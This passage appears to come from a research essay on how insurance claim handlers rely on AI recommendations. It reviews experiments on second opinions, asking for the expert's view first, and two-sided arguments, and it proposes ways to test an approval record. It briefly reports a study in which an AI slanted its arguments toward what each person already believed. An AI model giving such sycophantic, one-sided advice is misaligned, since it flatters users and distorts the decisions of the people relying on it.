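Real people adjust their reliance on AI less precisely. Mishra and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people relied less on the AI after seeing a dissenting second opinion, whether or not the AI was right. In another experiment, people relied too much on panels of AI advisers that agreed unanimously.

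A different proposal is that the agent ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or present the best case for both sides. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes related designs, including one called evaluative AI, that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Researchers have tested asking first in several settings, with mixed results. Dreyfuss and Hoong also randomly varied whether specialists had to state a probability before seeing the second piece of information, which was either the application or the AI's signal. This requirement made no systematic difference to their decisions.

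No study seems to have tested two-sided advice directly. The closest evidence is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which found that people's choices became more alike after AI advice, even though the AI slanted its arguments towards what each person already thought. The effect was larger in tasks where a greater share of the AI's arguments opposed the person's view. This suggests that opposing arguments influence people, although the tasks may have differed in other ways. Greater similarity does not necessarily mean that people are deciding more independently, and handlers who all hear the same arguments for both sides from one assistant may still make the same mistake.

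Two equally persuasive cases would also mislead a handler if a laboratory report had all but settled the cause. The format suits questions with two defensible answers, such as whether a valve weakened by limescale "burst". An insurer could test the format by randomly varying which case comes first and counting how often handlers choose the first one. It could then compare the result with how much an assistant sways handlers when it argues for one randomly chosen side.

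### Testing the record itself

The findings on ratings, explanations, simplified signals and reduced checking come from experiments on people, but none of the experiments involved a full approval loop. The results on the doctor who stops testing, the comparison of second opinions and the weights for the two branches come from models that assume people reason correctly. The parts of the approval record have some support, but no experiment has tested them together, so the case for the whole record rests on argument.

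An insurer could run that experiment on old claims whose cause it already knows. Half the handlers would see a plain count of earlier approvals, and the other half the full record. In some series, the assistant's recommendation would be wrong and most of the first views would contradict it. The record is useful if handlers who see it reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the sound ones.
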